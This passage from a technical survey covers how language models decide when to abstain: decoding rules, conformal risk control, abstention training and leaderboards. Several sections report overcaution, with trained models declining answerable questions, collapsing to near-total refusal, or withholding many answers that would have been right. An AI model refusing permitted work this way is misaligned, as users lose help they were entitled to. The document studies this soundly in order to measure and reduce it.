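On English-to-German translation with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the BLEU score rose from 19.73 with a single version to 20.89 with four, for the same number of comparisons. Four separately trained models reached 21.24 but required four times as much training.

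The evidence on made-up content is weaker. On a news summarisation task, the single version scored 23.56 on an automatic check of factual consistency, and four versions with pooled outputs scored 26.07. But an ordinarily trained model with standard MBR decoding scored 27.50. Only the four separately trained models, with comparisons averaged within each model, clearly beat that, at 32.86.

Daheim and colleagues also used expected loss to decide when to abstain. They ranked German-to-English translations by expected loss and kept only those with the lowest values, to see whether quality improved as they kept fewer. Quality improved when the outputs came from random sampling, even with a single model, and improved more with several. The single-model version failed completely when the outputs came from beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts at each step. Beam search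 tends to produce near-copies of one sentence, so agreement among them is probably weak evidence of quality.

The share of translations to keep was set in advance, so this test measured how well the method ranked them. It doesn't show that the method would abstain at the right point for a given penalty. Averaging over versions is also unlikely to remove an error that they all learned from the same data.

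### Building an answer that no sample gave

When the candidates are whole sentences, MBR decoding has to pick one of them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each response into the form the task needs, such as a label, a set of items or a number, and then calculate the best answer in that form. The result may differ from every sampled response.

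Suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and three sampled answers are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". If each wrongly included ocean and each missing ocean counts as one error, the best answer contains every ocean that appears in at least half of the samples. Each ocean appears in only one of the three, so the best answer is the empty set, and the system abstains even though none of the samples did.

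That cut-off of one half follows from the loss. If the loss from a wrong item is L times the loss from a missing one, including an item with probability p of being correct has an expected loss of L(1 − p), and leaving it out has an expected loss of p. The system should include the item when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is the threshold t of the answering rule. A developer can therefore make the list more cautious by raising L, without retraining.

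Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from four models and tested the method on questions with several right answers:

| Model | Errors per question, beam search | Errors, best of the samples | Errors, constructed answer | F1, beam search → constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.729 | 0.548 → 0.576 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.684 → 0.684 |
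| Qwen3 4B | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.509 → 0.511 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.695 → 0.698 |

Constructed answers contained 10% to 18% fewer errors than those from beam search. F1 hardly changed in three of the four models. It measures overlap, and an empty answer scores zero when there is something to find. So the benefit depends a lot on whether the user values leaving out doubtful items. The gains were largest when the samples varied most. On questions with a single answer, the method reduces to voting and gained practically nothing over beam search.

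In the oceans example, the accepted answer was the Pacific and the Atlantic, so the empty set counts as two errors and "Pacific" alone as only one. Abstaining minimised the expected loss under the model's mistaken beliefs.

Tomov and colleagues prove that if the chosen answer has a high expected loss under the model's distribution, that distribution must be far from the true answer. The chosen answer has, by definition, the lowest expected loss, so the true answer's can't be lower. A low expected loss doesn't guarantee that the distribution is close to the true answer, because samples that all repeat one error give a value of zero.

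### Rules that weigh the worst outcomes

MBR decoding is risk-neutral: it minimises the average loss, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. The usual risk-averse alternative is to minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction s of outcomes. With s = 0.1, only the worst tenth of outcomes matters, and with s = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

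In the bridge example with s = 0.3, the best year is 1924. It is never more than 12 years off, while 1934 is 22 years off in its worst 30% of cases. But no sample supports 1924, and its average error is 11.25 years, compared with 7.25 for 1934. A rule that guards against large errors can therefore select an answer that is almost certainly false.

CVaR behaves more sensibly when abstaining is an option. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs L. If the chance of error is at least s, the worst share contains only wrong answers, and abstaining is better. Otherwise it contains 1 − p wrong answers and s − (1 − p) right ones, and its average is above zero when

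p > 1 − s/(1 + L).

With s = 1, this is the usual threshold, L/(1 + L). When L = 1, lowering s from 1 to 0.2 raises the threshold from 50% to 90%, the same as for a risk-neutral system with L = 9. For questions whose answers are simply right or wrong, a developer can get the same behaviour by raising L.

#### Tests on language models

Most tests of CVaR on language models apply it during training. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and online comments without abuse. They began with all the examples, so that the model saw some successes, then focused increasingly on those with the lowest rewards. Their method's advantage over ordinary preference training was largest on the most negative and toxic prompts.

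A model trained this way has one fixed level of risk aversion. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes s as an input, so that an operator can change it at inference time. They trained at five values of s and tested at four others. On a safety task, with a model of only 70 million parameters, the average scores for the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses were as follows (higher means less harmful):

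| Version | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Starting model, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Putting the risk level in the prompt of an untrained model achieved far less than training. Training on the worst 10% gave better scores in both columns, so risk aversion did not worsen results on this measure. On film reviews, the model trained on the worst 10% scored higher than the one trained on the worst 90% when measured on the worst 20% (0.66 versus 0.29), but lower on the worst 80% (0.79 versus 0.89), though results varied widely between runs.

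A risk-averse rule can also work entirely at inference time. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, sample several responses, collect several satisfaction ratings R for each, and choose the response with the highest value of

−(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βR)),

where a larger β gives low ratings more weight. With β = 1, a response that everyone rates 7 has a value of 7. One that half the raters give 10 and half give 5 has a higher average, 7.5, but a value of only about 5.7, so the rule picks the first. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement among raters and fewer very bad outcomes, with competitive average quality. When they have no ratings from several people, they rescore slightly altered versions of a response with a reward model.

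In all three studies, the risk is an abusive, harmful or unpopular response. A response can be none of these and still be false, so we can learn little from the results about caution in factual claims.

### Conformal risk control

All the rules so far rely on the model's samples or a reward model's scores. Conformal risk control instead uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off that keeps the average loss below a chosen level α. Moon's external threshold also used such questions, but only to correct the model's confidence, and it did not guarantee an error rate.

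Suppose a system answers when its confidence is at least λ, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. The developer runs it on n labelled questions and picks the lowest λ for which

total loss on the n questions + 1 ≤ α(n + 1).

With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.10, a cut-off qualifies only if the system makes at most 9 errors. With fewer than 9 questions and the same α, no cut-off qualifies, even one that produces no errors.

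The extra 1 counts the new question as one the system gets wrong. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The expected loss on it is then at most α, however poor the confidence measure is.

#### What the guarantee requires and leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) both require the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must have an upper limit and never increase as the cut-off gets stricter, and the strictest setting must meet the target. The 2026 paper also requires the model to stay fixed during calibration.

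*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled questions as well as over new questions, so an unlucky labelled set can produce a cut-off that is too loose. A system can also meet a 10% error target overall while making far more errors on medical questions, if it makes fewer on others.

The loss above counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. If the system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, it meets a 10% target even though half its answers are wrong. Users usually care about selective risk, the error rate among the answers they see. But selective risk can rise when the cut-off becomes stricter, for example if the few most confident answers are wrong, and this violates one of the conditions.

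*Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that without this condition the actual loss can exceed the target by any amount, up to the maximum possible loss. Two later papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that one more labelled example shouldn't meaningfully change the cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the method still works if there are enough labelled examples for the number of cut-offs being considered.

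Kotte controls selective risk directly, using statistical tests that don't need the condition. The procedure tests cut-offs from strictest to loosest and stops at the first that fails. The error rate among the answers given is then below the target with 90% probability.

Such certificates are reliable but hard to get. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict error target, and the best of three tests certified only 80 of them. All 80 stayed within their error targets on the test data. In most of the rest, the model's underlying error rate was too high.

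A guarantee for each individual prompt is possible but has more requirements. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that samples repeatedly on one prompt until it can certify that hallucinations are rare enough, then returns a fresh sample. The fresh sample must be independent of the earlier ones, which rules out greedy decoding and beam search. The procedure also needs a way to recognise hallucinations.

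#### Declining programming tasks

Two systems with the same guarantee can have very different coverage. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides whether a model should attempt a programming task. They calibrated it with Learn Then Test, a method related to conformal risk control. Learn Then Test keeps the average loss below a limit with a chosen probability, here 90%.

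The loss for an attempted task is the chance that three random attempts would all be wrong, and the model should decline if this loss exceeds a tolerance of 0.2. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, the loss is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the model should decline. It should attempt the task if its success rate is above about 42%.

To estimate its chances of solving a new task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test inputs, and the system runs every program on every input. Programs whose outputs match on every input go into one group, even if their code differs. If no group is large enough, the system declines the task. The system discards inputs that make no sense, because good programs may handle them differently. For example, when asked for the Fibonacci number at position −3, one program might report an error and another might return 0.

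With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, a set of nearly 1,000 short Python problems, this system had to decline about 30% of tasks to meet the tolerance. A version that used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is under the model, had to decline over 80%. Both kept the risk within the tolerance, so the difference in coverage came from the confidence measure. Running the programs shows whether they behave the same way, which can't be determined from the probability of their text.

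Even the better system was often too cautious. In the main comparison on the same problems, fewer than half of the tasks it declined for this model should have been declined.

#### When the questions change

Conformal guarantees don't hold if new questions differ from the labelled ones. Kotte calibrated cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from news text to social media posts. The error rate exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the cut-off after each observed error didn't reduce that number. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable, but Kotte points out that any such adjustment still leads to heavy abstention when the model's error rate is far above the target.

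Zhou and colleagues got better results when they calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. They report no significant drop, but their figures vary by model. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of declined tasks that should have been declined fell from 73% with calibration on HumanEval to 41% with calibration on MBPP. For WizardCoder, another code model, it rose from 61% to 72%.

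Kotte did find a monitor that stayed within the target in all 16 cases. It tracks the evidence for each cut-off and allows answers only while that evidence is strong enough, but it has to be given the right answer to every question, including those it declined. Kotte also proved that if feedback covers only the questions a system answers, no method can guarantee the target under every possible shift unless it answers nothing. User complaints have this limitation, because users can't report mistakes in answers they never saw. To keep such a guarantee, a developer would also have to check what the model would have said on the questions it declined.

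## Training models to abstain

A confidence cut-off tuned on labelled questions can hide a model's doubtful answers, but the model still produces them. The methods in this section instead use examples or rewards to teach the model when to say "I don't know" itself. They differ from Bounded DPO, which only limits how confident a model becomes during preference training.

### What each reward encourages

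A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else never favours abstaining, for the same reason that right-or-wrong grading doesn't.

A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer gives the answering rule with L = 1, so abstaining is better when the chance of being right, p, is below 50%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues reward accurate confidence instead. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reasons, answers, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for a right answer, minus a Brier penalty for misjudging its chances:

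1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains by reporting its confidence honestly and also by being right more often. If p is 0.3, the three schemes pay the following on average:

| What the model does | 1 or 0 | 1, 0 or −1 | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and claims 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
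| Answers and claims 30% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| Answers and claims 0% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | Not an option |

An answer with 0% confidence earns the same as an abstention does under the three-level reward. If the model could claim only 0% or 100% confidence, the two schemes would be identical.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, would also encourage honest confidence but could reward deliberate wrong answers more than honest guesses. If a guess has a 0.3 chance of being correct, giving it with honest confidence would earn an average of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence would earn 0. Under the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the honest guess averages 0.09, so it still beats the deliberate error.

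The reward for being right is just as necessary, because with the Brier penalty alone the honest guess would average −0.21 and the deliberate error would again earn 0.

Damani and colleagues report that their method greatly improved calibration on a range of datasets while keeping accuracy high, including on questions unlike those used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The new method also beat separate classifiers trained to estimate confidence afterwards. It doesn't make a model abstain, so a developer still needs an external threshold.

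### From labels to rewards

The older way to teach a model to abstain is to fine-tune it on examples of abstention. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, finds questions that a model can't answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning as a baseline for their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong.

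This treats many doubtful questions as ones the model can answer. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. Training the model to give the correct answer to such a question may teach it to guess. The labels can also go out of date, as can the examples used to train hedging.

TruthRL uses the three-level reward and needs no such labels. It trains the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Abstentions therefore become more likely when all the other responses in the group are wrong, since they score above average, and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones, since they then score below it.

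Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are Llama's averages over the four sets when it had no documents to consult:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
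| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

A model that withheld answers at random would make fewer errors overall, but its error rate among the remaining answers would stay the same. R-Tuning did no better than this with Llama, but with Qwen it lowered the error rate among answers from 73% to 54%. TruthRL clearly beat random withholding in both models. In Llama, it removed more than 32 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost only about one right answer.

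Training only on right answers increased errors, probably because it taught the model to state facts it hadn't learned. Scoring abstentions as errors gave the highest accuracy and eliminated abstention, as expected, because a guess could then score no worse than an abstention.

### How a model can end up abstaining on everything

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on the 70% of training questions that are hard, and a 95% chance on the 30% that are easy. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering scores an average of −2.2 on a hard question and +0.8 on an easy one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages +0.24 per question overall. Answering everything averages −1.30.

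A model trained to abstain can improve quickly by answering less often, whatever the question. If its decision to answer depends on something all questions share, such as a general inclination to answer, training on hard questions lowers that inclination, and the model leaves easy questions unanswered too.

The model then has trouble recovering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a model that answers with probability a. The push from the reward is proportional to

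a(1 − a) × the value of answering.

At a = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25, but at a = 0.001 it is about 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal that answering easy questions would increase its reward.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (the "KL anchor" of the title). Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull back towards that model contains the same factor, a(1 − a), as the reward's pull, so the two fade together. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.30 towards 0, so a developer watching the training curve sees steady improvement.

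The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of short factual questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

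A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900 and then answered most of these questions again. The timing comes from a single run at this size, so it could differ in another.

#### When a larger penalty stops mattering

GRPO has a further problem because it usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the spread. Once the model rarely answers, training therefore treats every penalty as if it were 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so training would encourage answers that have only a 50% to 82% chance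 of being right.

TruthRL avoids this distortion because its penalty is already 1. Che and colleagues also suggest that its training questions may not have been hard enough to cause a collapse. That can't fully explain every run, because without documents, Qwen2.5 7B started with more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG's test questions, yet still answered about a third of them after TruthRL. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the model also had to choose with its first token whether to answer or abstain, and a model that writes its abstentions freely may behave differently.

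#### Keeping abstention out of training

Their remedy is to make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only once the model is in use. The reward resembles the one Damani and colleagues use, but gives correctness twice the weight of the confidence penalty. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer, so the gain from a small improvement in accuracy vanishes as p approaches zero. With double weight, the expected reward is p² + p, so a small improvement still raises it noticeably when p is near zero.

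On the same mixture of questions, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69% and its coverage from 47% to about 80%. The researchers used a simple classifier to read the confidence from the network's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can put that confidence into words.

### Rewarding a useful abstention

Answering "I don't know" is little help to a user who left something out of the question. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward the model for identifying what is missing as well as for abstaining. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y, so the model should abstain and ask about y.

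They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked responses that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for questions from AbstentionBench. They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture in which about 30% of questions were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
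| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information identified | −1 | 1 |

These rewards teach a model to recognise faulty questions but not to recognise when it doesn't know the answer. On a sound question the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly, guessing scores 0.05 on average, while abstaining loses a full point.

After training, the model abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in a test of about 2,900 questions, up from 9.4%. It also identified the missing information in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. It abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 18.8% before training. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52.2% of the unanswerable questions but only 8.5% of the answerable ones.

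Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the trained model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

Learning to abstain seems to have limited how much the model of Liang and colleagues improved on answerable questions. Accuracy rose from 48.8% in the starting model to 57.2%, but it reached 67.5%, about ten points higher, when they left the unanswerable questions out of training. Liang and colleagues say the gains did not hurt performance on answerable questions, but they base this on the comparison with the starting model.

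Prompting alone provided much of the same benefit. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the starting model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 59.2%, and the model identified the missing information in 44.4% of those questions.

### Better answers or better selection

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it chooses better which questions to answer, or simply because training improved its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two by comparing methods at equal coverage. If c is coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, selective risk is

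r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

A measures how much training improved the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. D measures how much training improved the model's choice of which questions to answer, and is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 of them, including 24 it would have got wrong (D = 0.8). That leaves 26 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 37%. If training also corrects five more answers than it spoils, 21 errors remain and the risk falls to 30%, but this further drop is unrelated to abstention.

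Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. About 84% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer, compared with 59% for a threshold on the starting model's token probabilities and 85% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

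They then trained the models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. To estimate confidence, they used a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal state as input and is trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives the average selective risk, with all methods in a row compared at the same coverage. UCPO is a later method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

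| Method that sets the coverage | That method | Starting model with a threshold | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

A threshold on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Accuracy training with a threshold performed about as well as TruthRL. Its small average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, while TruthRL was very slightly ahead on the other two models.

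A developer can change the threshold at any time, but changing how often TruthRL answers requires retraining the model, and even that may not work. In theory, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues tried three values in that range, and coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Wei and colleagues found a larger effect for Llama with retrieved documents, where coverage fell from 85% to 66%.

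#### A separate judge of the answers

Training can also improve the confidence measure that the threshold uses, without changing the answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They trained a "selector", a modified copy of the model that reads a question and a proposed answer and predicts whether the answer is right. An external threshold then determined which answers to show.

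They used TriviaQA for training and tested on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, which are questions that people typed into Google. A right answer earned 1 − t, an error cost t, and an abstention earned 0. These are averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | Natural Questions: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
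| Threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's corrected confidence | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed about 50% more answers than the original model's corrected confidence did, and fewer of them were wrong. On Natural Questions, it still ranked answers better, but every method scored below zero. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it showed were wrong, more than twice what the threshold allows.

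Strict grading accounts for some of this. The researchers reviewed a sample of responses and found many that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as errors. After those corrections, the selector scored −0.004 on Natural Questions (95% interval −0.015 to +0.006), and no method clearly beat always abstaining.

The comparisons between reinforcement learning variants were inconclusive because results varied widely across the three runs of each. One difficulty, the reverse of the collapse, arises when every response in a group is an attempted answer. Changing the threshold then lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so their scores relative to the group average don't change. A model has to abstain sometimes before training can teach it when to do so. Raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only about 2 points, even in models whose training reward had depended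 on the threshold.

### When training carries over to new subjects

Abstention learned on one kind of question can transfer poorly to another. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on grade-school math problems. Before this training, the model solved 83.0%. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%, and nearly three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. TruthRL raised accuracy slightly, to 84.6%, and reduced errors from 16.3% to 12.7%. TruthRL's reward, which depends on the model's own successes, apparently transferred better than R-Tuning's fixed examples of "I don't know".

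*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested abstention-tuned models on a harder change of subject, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The benchmark has 700 questions that the game's wiki could answer by March 2025 and 300 about things added later, such as copper horse armor. Models receive five passages from the older wiki and may also use what they learned in training. An abstention counts as correct only if the response states that the model lacks the information. A response that denies copper horse armor exists is not counted, because the model has no basis for that claim.

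Two of the models, called Trust-Align, were trained with preference optimization to answer only from supplied documents. Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt template, so the table also includes results for its starting model with that template. The two attempt rates marked "about" were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
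| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's template | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |

The Trust-Align models declined to answer more than half of the questions they could have tried. Their strict training explains only some of this, since for 91% of the questions the search returned the passage the question was written from. Most of Abstain-R1's apparent gain over plain Qwen2.5-3B came from the prompt template.

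Thakur and colleagues conclude that tuning moved these models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering, not beyond it. They compared the models with the best results from 40 other model configurations, many of them much larger, which is a demanding standard for a 3-billion-parameter model. Each model did improve on its own starting point. If Qwen2.5-3B had withheld replies at random until it attempted 43.6% of answerable questions, its correct abstention would have risen to about 71%, well below Trust-Align's 89.3%. With the same template, Abstain-R1's correct abstention rose by 12 points, while its attempt rate fell by fewer than 3 points.

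The Trust-Align models learned little about which of their answers were likely to be right. On the answerable questions that each attempted, the 3B Trust-Align model had an accuracy of 52.2% and its starting model 50.3%. The starting model had scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, so the trained model withheld many answers that would have been correct.

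## Measuring caution against helpfulness

A model trained to abstain usually gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones, as the Trust-Align models did on questions about Minecraft. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be, so two people can rank the same models in opposite orders and both be right.

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. A has higher accuracy over all the questions, 60% to 50%. But if a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 10L. B leads by 40 to 20 at L = 1, and by 20 to −60 at L = 3. The two scores are equal at L = 1/3, so B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

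### One model at several cut-offs

Now suppose that A and B are the same model, except that B withholds the 40 answers it is least confident in. Of these, 10 would have been right and 30 wrong. Withholding the 10 right answers is over-abstention. Those answers don't appear in B's output, so a tester has to find them by making the model answer the questions it declined.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 6 points when it was told that errors carried no penalty. This suggests that it could have correctly answered roughly a tenth of the questions on which it usually abstained.

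A risk-coverage curve shows every possible cut-off at once. The tester ranks the model's answers by confidence, then plots selective risk as coverage grows. If the 20 most confident answers include 1 error and the next 40 include 9, the curve passes through these points:

| Answers given | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 20 | 20% | 5% | 40% |
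| Most confident 60 (model B) | 60% | 17% | 40% |
| All 100 (model A) | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of questions declined. When this model declines 40% of the questions, its accuracy rises from 60% on all questions to 83% on the ones it answers, compared with 100% under perfect ranking.

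Some evaluations summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it. This is convenient, but it counts performance at levels of coverage that nobody would use. For example, a hospital that needs an error rate below 5% has no reason to care how a model performs when it answers every question.

A utility profile plots the score against the penalty:

| Penalty L | Answers all 100 | Answers 60 | Answers 20 | Answers none |
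|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 19 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | −60 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 | −300 | −40 | 10 | 0 |

The answering rule explains why the leader changes. The 40 least confident answers are right 25% of the time, so they are worth giving only when the threshold is below 25%, which means a penalty below 1/3. The middle 40 are right 77.5% of the time, so they are worth giving up to a penalty of about 3.4.

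Regret is how far a score falls short of the best available. A perfect selector would give the 60 right answers and withhold the rest, scoring 60 at any penalty. Measured against that, regret is simply

over-abstentions + L × wrong answers.

At L = 9, model B has a regret of 10 + 90 = 100. Half of this comes from a poor choice of cut-off, because answering only the 20 questions it was most confident about would have scored 10 instead of −40. The other 50 points come from imperfect ranking of questions by confidence, which no cut-off in the table can fix. A developer can correct the cut-off in an afternoon, but improving the ranking may take further training or a better confidence measure.

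### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the best-known current leaderboard that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

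The models can't search the web or consult documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct, and "28.0" incorrect. The grader is a language model that Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did.

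The benchmark reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the answering rule's score at L = 1. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partially correct + declined).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Model A's rate is 100% because it never abstained. Model B gave wrong answers to 10 of 50 such questions and abstained on the rest, so its rate is 20%. This rate differs from the chance that an answer is false, which is 40% for A and 17% for B.

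The difference matters in real results. Four models from the launch in November 2025 are shown below, with the wrong answers and the last column calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of right or wrong answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 | 50% |
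| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |

In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model. But a user who chose it on that basis alone would have picked the least reliable of the four models compared here. It had so little factual knowledge that its answers were false more often than the others'.

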